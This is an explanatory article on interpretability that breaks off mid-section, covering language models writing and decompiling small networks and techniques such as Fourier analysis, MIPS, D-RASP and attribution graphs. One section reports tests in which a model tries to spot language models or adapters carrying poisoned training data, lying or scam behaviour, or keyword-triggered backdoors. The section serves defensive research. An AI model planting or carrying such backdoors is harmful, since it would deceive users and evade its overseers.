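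In the replication, Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra wasn't reproducing a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues asked it for one network that plays a mirror image of the game and another that plays it upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either.

They also asked several models for the same strategy as a Python program. The table shows the average scores on Breakout.

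| Model | Released | Python program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Opus 5.5's score of 112 includes two zeros from runs where it reached its output limit before writing any weights. Each Python score comes from a single program, so small differences mean little. But Opus 5 could clearly program a good strategy well before any model could write one as weights, which suggests that the new skill is translating a program into a network. Maier reached the same view from the original post and complained that it had left out this comparison with ordinary code.

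### Reading the program back

If Astra had translated a program into weights, it should be possible to translate the weights back into a program. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to Opus 5.5 and to a fresh copy of Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. Both models could analyse the weights with Python but had instructions not to run the network or the game. Each produced a Python program within about six minutes.

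Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Both also averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. Their descriptions of the six neurons matched Astra's original design notes and showed no connection to the bricks, so the network plays well without any information about its targets.

The two models succeeded again when they knew nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs formed a 10-by-10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. They also decompiled three weaker networks by other models, which had scores of 336, 14 and 1. In every state tested, they reproduced the networks' mistakes. This is better evidence than success on a good network, because a model that had simply written a sensible Breakout program would not have made the same mistakes.

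Opus 5.5's network has second-layer weights of only about 3, so its neurons don't always switch fully on or off. Its Python version matches it exactly on boards that can occur in the game, but not on impossible ones, such as a board with two balls. Astra's network doesn't have this problem.

The weights look designed. Astra's network uses 4% of its weights and Opus 5.5's uses 6%, and the typical non-zero weight is 10 in one and 30 in the other. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 21 transformers that another team, Singh and colleagues, had written for language tasks, where 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

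### What models see in trained networks

Takehi and colleagues trained their own networks on Breakout, Pong, Freeway and Pac-Man, and Astra identified all four games from the weights. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each got 12 out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models must have used something in how the weights were arranged.

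That arrangement is mostly a map of the board. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell. The prompt listed the kinds, such as the player, moving objects and obstacles. During training, a weight changes in proportion to the value that arrives through it. If the player's paddle never enters a cell, the input for the paddle in that cell is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The larger weights therefore show where the paddle has been.

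A person can also see this by plotting the size of the weights leaving each cell, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke did with a few lines of code. In such a plot, the player in Breakout appears as a row along the bottom and the player in Pac-Man as the corridors of a maze.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment, and asked Astra about each one three times.

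| Game | What Astra worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole. Moles pop up in nine holes, and the player hits them with the "do nothing" action. | The nine holes, the fact that some held something dangerous, and the name of the game | That "do nothing" hits a mole. Astra thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. |
| The player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it. | The moving hazards, the target on the bottom row, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards. Astra called the game Frogger every time. |
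| The player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. | In one run, that "up" and "down" fire shots | In the other two runs, that the player shoots at all. No run noticed that a missed shot can come back and hit the player. |

Astra read the layout rather than guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained much less, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Astra's one success with the shooter also came from reasoning. It noted that the player never left its row, yet "up" and "down" had strong weights, and concluded that they had to do something other than move the player. It gave this answer a confidence of 64%.

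An auditor would mainly want to know what the network does with the objects, which depends on the later layers. The hidden neurons, unlike the inputs, had no labels, so a model has to infer what they represent. This is Olah's problem of dividing up the activations. Astra's Breakout network avoids it because each working neuron has one function.

The comparison between written and trained networks isn't entirely fair, because they were read under different conditions. The models that decompiled Astra's network had Python and the game's source code, and their task was to write a program. Astra read the trained networks without tools and only had to describe the game. Goworek and colleagues don't report a decompilation of a PPO network under the conditions used for Astra's network, so their study can't show how much of the gap would remain. Other researchers have recovered programs from a few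 small trained transformers.

A single success can also be misleading. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model, running on his own computer, could identify games from network weights. Goworek and colleagues gave the same model 33 attempts at each of the four networks, and it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. A user who tried it only once could conclude either that it can identify the games or that it can't.

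### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this kind of writing because a few rules are enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues then tried a task without such rules by asking Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra again had to write the weights in one reply, without access to the pictures.

| Method | Correct on 10,000 test pictures |
|---|---|
| Weights that Astra wrote (average of three networks) | 50% |
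| Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit | 82% |
| A network of the same shape after ordinary training | 97% |

Random guessing would get about 10%, so Astra turned some general knowledge of digits into weights. The first layer detects ink in certain regions, strokes and the insides of loops, and the second compares the results with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. Astra did just as well, at 49%, when the researchers asked for a network that reads digits turned on their side, so it probably hadn't memorised a known solution.

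Goworek and colleagues conclude that models write good weights only when there is a program to translate. The digit result fits this, but a lack of data could also explain it. Astra had the source code for Breakout, which defines the game completely. It had no examples of digits, while the other two methods in the table used 60,000. Testing Astra after it has studied some of the pictures would help to separate the two explanations.

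### Language models with hidden changes

Reading weights would be most useful for language models, but the evidence there is weaker. Takehi and colleagues' most striking result was the improvement in maths on a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra found that the model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, traced this to two layers, and changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) to suppress the repetition. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

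Maier points out, and the original post acknowledges, that this removes an obstacle without adding any mathematical ability. The same approach did almost nothing for a model that rarely repeated itself. It also isn't clear how much Astra understood. Astra's edit raised the score only to 14.1% when it had half as many runs of the network to learn from. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a score may come from search rather than understanding.

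Some of the skill may be familiarity with published research. Astra found exactly the parts of small language models that copy earlier text, but it used a method that Elhage and colleagues had already described. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, says he thinks the abilities probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by people.

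Takehi and colleagues suggested that models might one day audit other models without running them, but didn't test the idea. Goworek and colleagues tested it with pairs of small language models, or pairs of *adapters* (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves), in which one member had a harmful change. Astra was told that one of the two was bad, and could read the weights as text but couldn't run code.

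| Harmful change | Times Astra picked the right one |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples throughout a model's training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned examples added after training | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with behaviour that a keyword sets off | 13 of 32, and 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 out of 32 only about 1% of the time, but that result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained only two harmful and two harmless adapters of that kind and reused them. They probably got the perfect score because they had trained the two models separately from the start, so the weights differed far more than in the pair where one model was a slightly altered copy of the other.

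In none of these tests did Astra find the keyword or correctly describe what the harmful model would do.

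## Recovering a program from a small trained network

Researchers have had more success with much smaller networks trained on a single task, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets match. These tasks are exactly defined, so researchers know the correct output for every input and only have to find how the network computes it. Several algorithms might solve the task, and the network could have learned any of them, or something that no programmer would call an algorithm.

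The work usually goes like this:

1. Fix the inputs the explanation has to cover and the outputs it has to predict.
2. Find the units of representation, meaning the neurons, directions or states that carry information about the input.
3. Change or remove those units to see which ones affect the output.
4. Propose an algorithm that uses the units that matter.
5. Replace parts of the network with steps of the algorithm and compare the outputs.

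Finding the units is Olah's problem of dividing up the activations.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a small image network has to represent three features (a car, a cat and a tree) with only two neurons. The two activations are then the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart. (The activations in this example can be negative, as the values passed between a transformer's layers can.)

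| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to cats and trees. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Fitting three features into two neurons is a small example of superposition.

The next layer can still separate the features. To detect a cat, it multiplies the two activations by the cat's coordinates, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. It does the same for the car and the tree.

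| Picture | Activations | Car reading | Cat reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and cat | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car, cat and tree | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a picture contains only one feature, the network represents it perfectly. Two features weaken each other, and a picture with all three is represented the same way as an empty one. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features rarely occur together.

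It also complicates causal interventions. If an analyst sets neuron 2 to zero while the network processes a picture of a cat, the cat and tree readings both become 0.25. The analyst learns that neuron 2 helps to tell cats from trees, but would be wrong to label it "cat" or "tree". Removing the cat direction from the activations works better, but on a picture of a car it still lowers the car reading from 1 to 0.75, because three directions on a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

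Another option is *patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another. For example, the analyst shows the network a picture of a car but replaces two activations with those from a picture of a cat. If the output changes to "cat", the later layers must be using those activations. Finding a feature in the activations doesn't establish this, because the rest of the network may not use it.

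### Addition on a circle

The standard example of the whole procedure is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network in that paper adds two numbers modulo 113. It gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It turns each input number into a list of 128 activations, called an *embedding*, then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

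The individual weights look meaningless, but activations throughout the network rise and fall at regular intervals as an input goes from 0 to 112. This pattern suggested using a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. With 113 inputs, the waves can have 56 different frequencies. Only six were strong in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

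A wave of frequency k turns the input a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Adding b means turning by a further angle wb, and two identities from school trigonometry give the new point:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network turns back by wc:

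cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

A single slow wave would be a poor judge. With k = 1, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding up waves of several frequencies. Here are the scores for 100 + 50, with equal weight on each wave for simplicity:

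| Frequency k | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 38 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Regular waves alone would be weak evidence for such a specific algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the identities in the weights. The table of weights that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores turned out to have only ten directions of any importance, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the neurons' activations added up to roughly

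44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. Lower is better.

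| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that the identities call for | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions between the neurons and the scores | 5.27 |

A network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of about 4.73, so removing ten of the 512 directions left this network worse than guessing.

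An exact description of the network would leave the loss unchanged, but the middle of the table shows improvements. The formula captures the part of the network that does the addition and leaves out some noise that slightly interferes with it. It explains 95% of the variation in the scores, so it is a very good approximation but far from a byte-for-byte match.

Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain a sudden improvement during training. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier versions of the network and tested each with only the five frequencies, then with those frequencies removed. They found that the circle method had developed gradually between passes 1,400 and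 9,400, while the test results hardly changed. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

### Other algorithms and other units

Nanda and colleagues found much the same method when they varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the prime number. But later researchers found that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Architecture also affects the method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that don't rely on the trigonometric identities.

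For example, a network could take the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The line from the centre of the circle through that midpoint is at an angle of w(a + b)/2, or half a turn from it, so the angle also depends on the sum. But if a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Such a network could get every sum right, but its weaker scores on those pairs could still reveal the method.

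An analyst can also miss an algorithm by looking for the wrong units. Networks can learn to *multiply* modulo a prime, and earlier analyses found that they seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
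| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

As powers of 3, the numbers 4 and 5 have exponents 4 and 5, which add to 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, the exponent of 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. The network also multiplies by adding exponents. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the embedding again has only a few strong frequencies.

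The weights were the same in both analyses. So when an analyst finds no simple description, the network may not have one, or the analyst may have measured it in the wrong units.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Nanda's group found the circle by hand. Other researchers have tried to automate the search, and the easiest place to start is a *recurrent* network, which reads its input one item at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its *state*, and updates it at each step:

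new state = F(old state, next item)

output = G(new state)

F and G are small networks. If the state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a *finite-state machine*, or *automaton*, and a table can describe it completely. An analyst who undoes control-flow flattening makes the same kind of table. The states of a trained network form tight clusters instead of repeating exactly, so the analyst treats each cluster as one state.

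Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe a system called MIPS that does this automatically and turns the table into Python. One of its networks adds two binary numbers, digit by digit from the lowest. About 10,000 recorded states fell into four clusters, enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and kept the labels that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry:

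| Old carry | Digits | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS then searched for short formulas that fit the table. With clearer names, the core of its program is:

```python
output = carry ^ x ^ y         # ^ is XOR
carry  = carry + x + y > 1
```

This is the column addition that children learn at school, in binary.

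Some networks store whole numbers instead of bits, and MIPS detects this from the spacing of their states. Suppose the state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5 × n + 0.2, where n is the stored whole number (1, 2, 4 or 5).

Mixing the numbers in a recurrent network's state, and unmixing them wherever the network uses them, changes its weights but not its behaviour. Random starting weights leave the state thoroughly mixed, so MIPS tries to undo the mixing before it looks for a program. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the program found without this step was too full of constants such as 198, 483 and −187 to be useful to a reader. With the step, MIPS found an equivalent program that simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

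MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks, though the networks performed all 62 perfectly in testing. It often failed by a small margin, because noise in the network put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. It also failed when the network stored a continuous quantity, as in tasks that require finding the most frequent digit so far.

GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 of the tasks from example inputs and outputs, including 11 that MIPS couldn't. It didn't use the networks' internals, so its programs aren't evidence of how the networks work.

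Once there is a program, conventional tools can check it. Michaud and colleagues used the proof tool Dafny to show that the recovered adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof covers the Python program but not the network. On a long enough input, the network's state might drift out of its clusters, and its output would then differ from the program's.

### Decompiling a transformer

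A transformer has no single state to cluster, because attention lets each position draw on all the earlier ones. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead translates the whole network into a program and then cuts the program down. The program is written in D-RASP, a variant of the RASP language that Tracr compiles into networks. The method works in the opposite direction from Tracr, starting from ordinary trained networks.

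Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total. At the start, the total at each position is a token part plus a position part. An attention head multiplies the totals at two positions together to decide how strongly to connect them, and such a product splits into separate terms:

(token + position) × (token′ + position′) = token × token′ + token × position′ + position × token′ + position × position′

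Each term becomes a line of the program. This also partly solves the units problem, because most of the program's variables describe tokens and positions, which have known meanings, rather than the network's unlabelled neurons.

The obstacle is *layer norm*, a step that subtracts the average of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation (a measure of their spread). It turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so doubling the input doesn't change the output. A sum that goes through this step no longer splits into independent terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that dividing by a fixed number instead would work almost as well. They prove that if this holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network on every input.

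The exact program may be very long. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare. The program for one four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines.

Nobody writes those lines out. *Causal pruning* first cuts whole connections between parts of the network, then individual paths, and finally individual comparisons inside the attention heads. To cut something, the method replaces its value with a constant. An optimiser decides what to cut by minimising

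(difference from the original network's outputs) + λ × (number of connections left)

A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program, so Huang and colleagues try many values. The 16-million-line program, translated from a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a text, shrank to three lines that compute each symbol's share of the text and pick the largest. The 56-line translation of a one-layer network for the same task shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

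The surviving lines still contain tables of numbers. The method replaces these with named operations, or *primitives*, from a library where possible. For example, `k == q` connects positions that hold the same value, and `k == q-1` connects each position to the one before. This worked for 34% of the attention comparisons but only 19% of the operations that neurons perform. People have to interpret the remaining tables, usually from coloured plots.

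Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs, and they keep the shortest such program. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position that the task scores. The successful programs matched the network on 95% of inputs on average. That would be far too low for a decompiled binary, because the other 5% could include an input that triggers a security flaw. It's more reasonable when the aim is to learn which algorithm a network uses, but the program can't replace the network.

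### A recovered program for brackets

One of the networks reads strings of opening brackets (`a`) and closing brackets (`b`), with never more than four open at once. At each position it has to list every symbol that could legally come next. With friendlier names, the recovered program is:

```
share  = aggregate(everything so far, symbol)
score  = rule(share)
answer = every symbol with a positive score
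```

The rule allows

- another `a` if share of `a` − share of `b` < 4 × share of the start marker
- a `b` if the share of `a` is larger than the share of `b`
- the end of the string if the two shares are equal

| Text so far | Share of `a` | Share of `b` | Share of start marker | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start a a b | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | `a` or `b` |
| start a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | `a` or end |
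| start a a a a | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | `b` only |

A programmer would probably have used a counter that goes up for each `a` and down for each `b`. The network uses each symbol's share of the string instead of its count, because attention computes averages. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share is the share of a single symbol. In the last row, the share of `a` exceeds the share of `b` by four times the marker's share, so four brackets are open.

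Here too, the analyst has to separate evidence from guesswork. Pruning established that the network relies on the shares of the symbols. But no primitive fitted the rule, so the inequalities are an interpretation of how that step behaves, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with 11 sample inputs.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained every network on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested it on inputs of up to 150. For each of the 11 algorithmic tasks, the table shows the network that performed best on long inputs.

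| Task | Correct on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the more common of two bits | 100% | Yes |
| Sort a list | 100% | Yes |
| Find the most frequent symbol | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copy a text in which no pair of neighbours repeats | 99.7% | Yes |
| Copy a text backwards, with no repeated symbols | 99.6% | Yes |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | Yes |
| Copy a text with no repeated symbols | 99.1% | Yes |
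| Find the more common bit in three interleaved texts | 97.9% | Yes |
| Tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 63.2% | No |
| Copy a text with repeated symbols | 0% | No |
| Add two binary numbers | 0% | No |

The split is just as clear between networks trained on the same task. One network trained to count got 99.3% of the longest inputs right and could be decompiled, while another got none right and couldn't be.

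The other 17 tasks were formal languages, sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the one for brackets. Here the pattern was weaker:

| Result | Number of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handled long inputs, decompiled | 9 | Brackets up to 2, 4 or 12 deep |
| Handled long inputs, not decompiled | 5 | Brackets up to 3 deep; `abab` repeated |
| Failed on long inputs, not decompiled | 3 | Strings of even length with an even number of 1s |

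Researchers had already conjectured a link between short programs and a network's ability to handle long inputs. A short RASP program usually applies the same steps to a text of any length, so a network that implements one should keep working on longer texts. A network that has learned separate shortcuts for short texts contains no such program to recover.

The five languages in the middle row show that the link isn't perfect. Their networks handled long inputs well but depended on layer norm in a way that no fixed number could reproduce. Brackets nested three deep failed even though two, four and twelve succeeded, which suggests a quirk of one network or a limit of the method rather than a difficulty in the task.

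When Huang and colleagues retrained the network for three interleaved texts from ten random starts, none reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs, but two could still be decompiled.

Networks that fail on long inputs might also be hard to decompile simply because the program has to reproduce their nonsense outputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When the program only had to match the network on short inputs, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still couldn't, so their mechanisms do seem to be more complicated, at least when expressed in D-RASP.

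Huang and colleagues think these failures reveal something about the networks rather than a fault in the method. They may be right about most of the failures, but the method can't distinguish a network with no short program from one whose program D-RASP can't express. The multiplication networks also seemed impossible to decompile until somebody rearranged the numbers. It makes sense for a reviewer to test a network on longer inputs first, because the test takes little work and a poor result suggests that decompilation will probably fail.

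Retraining also showed how much the recovered program depends on chance. All ten networks that found the most frequent symbol gave the same program, although pruning left them with seven different arrangements of parts. The nine decompiled networks that copied a text backwards gave four different programs.

### A network that tries every answer

Programmers wouldn't necessarily choose the algorithm that a network learns. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examines a two-layer transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula such as

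(A or B) and (B or not C)

and the network has to say whether any choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Here, setting B to true is enough. The formulas had ten such clauses and up to five variables, and the training set contained 1.2 million of them.

The analysis found a parser, which picks out the clauses, followed by a brute-force evaluator, which tries every combination of true and false. With five variables there are only 32 combinations, so this is practical, but the number doubles with each extra variable and passes a million billion at 50. Computer scientists know much faster methods for 2-SAT, and a reviewer who knew only that the network tested well on five variables might have assumed it used one of them.

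The paper also sets out formal conditions for accepting such an explanation. The network's intermediate values must correspond to the explanation's intermediate steps, and replacing part of the network with its supposed equivalent should leave the output almost unchanged.

The four studies differ a good deal in how directly they test the mechanism:

| Study | Units | Source of the algorithm | Main check |
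|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Sines and cosines | People studying the weights | Replacing and removing parts of the network |
| Michaud and colleagues | Clusters of states | Automatic search | Whether the program performs the task |
| Huang and colleagues | Tokens and positions | Automatic pruning, with people reading some of the tables | Whether the pruned program still matches the network |
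| *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* | Clauses and combinations of true and false | People studying the network | Agreement at each step, and replacing parts |

MIPS has the least direct check, because it only compares outputs and never intervenes on the network. But it derives its programs from the network's own states, so matching outputs are less likely to be a coincidence.

The choice of units also affects which tasks a method can handle. MIPS looks for bits and whole numbers, so it can't recover a program that finds the most common digit. D-RASP allows fractions and does this in three lines. A recurrent network can tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even with one bit that flips at every 1, and MIPS recovered that program, but the transformers never learned a version that worked on long texts.

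All of these networks are far smaller than a modern language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training text involves so many different tasks, but they suggest that it might contain short programs for some of them. One candidate is their program for copying a text. It records which symbol came before each position, then finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol there. If the text is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the copy has reached 23, the program finds the 6 that followed 23 and outputs it. Attention heads that do the same thing, called *induction heads*, also occur in real language models.

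## Explaining parts of a large language model

Analysts can translate these small networks into complete programs, but they can't do the same for a chatbot, partly because of its size. In the networks that Huang and colleagues translated, the number of variables grew tenfold with each layer. At that rate, the exact program for an 18-layer network, which is small for a language model, would have about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> variables before any pruning.

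Pruning can only uncover a short program if there is one, and nobody knows a short program for most of what a language model does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave an 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it continued with "basketball". No rule implies that answer. To predict it, a program has to store the fact, along with every other fact the model has learned. The model's parts also serve many tasks at once. Superposition spreads features across neurons, and a single weight can contribute to several unrelated behaviours.

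Analysts explain one behaviour at a time, often on a single input. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn against filling gaps in these explanations by asking how a person would do the task. A model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people can, so it probably uses a different method.

### Splitting activations into features

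A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. The analyst records lists of activations x while the model processes a lot of text, then trains two tables of weights:

a = f(W<sub>enc</sub> x)

copy of x = W<sub>dec</sub> a

The list a has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

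(squared difference between x and its copy) + λ × (penalty for active features)

so the autoencoder has to copy x accurately while leaving most of the entries in a at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

Take the small network that represented a car, a cat and a tree with two neurons, and suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions. For a picture of a cat, its readings are 0, 1 and 0, and one times the cat direction restores the activations exactly. For a picture of a car and a cat, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The copy is then

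0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.25, 0.43)

which is only half of the original. The missing half is the *reconstruction error*. Real autoencoders can learn to correct for some of this, but they leave errors too.

The autoencoder's features are unlabeled, so a researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label. Some features are easy to label, such as one that responds to the word "digital". Others are harder. For example, one of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

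An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. A *transcoder* has the same form but imitates the computation of an *MLP*, the block of neurons that each transformer layer contains along with its attention heads. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the running total at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This simplifies the resulting diagrams.

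They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with 10 million of these features. The new model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. The new model is a poor substitute for the original, so they use the features in a more limited way.

### Building an attribution graph

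An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another, and finally the output, on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active, roughly a hundred at each token.
2. At each layer, add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. Fix the attention patterns (which positions each head draws on) and the divisors in layer norm at the values they had in this run.
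3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one.
4. Remove the features and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features that play similar roles, by hand.

After step 2, the patched model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The only operations left between one feature and the next are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a feature's contribution is its activation times a weight. Here is an invented example for a feature that represents Texas, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

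| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction errors | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 3.2 |

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built the real graph for this prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

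The 0.7 in the table is an *error node*. Error nodes have links leading out but none leading in, so the graph shows that something contributed to the result, but not what it was or where it came from. The exact match in step 2 isn't evidence for the explanation, because the corrections guarantee it. A badly decompiled function would also match the original on every tested input if it came with a table of corrections for those inputs.

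Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also leaves out why a head attended to a particular token. It shows only what information the head moved. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the heads attend to.

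Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and it applies to only one prompt. A general map of the features is harder to make because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference.

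### How a model added 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because the right answer is known and people can easily explain how they would find it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received `calc: 36+59=`, the attribution graph showed two main paths.

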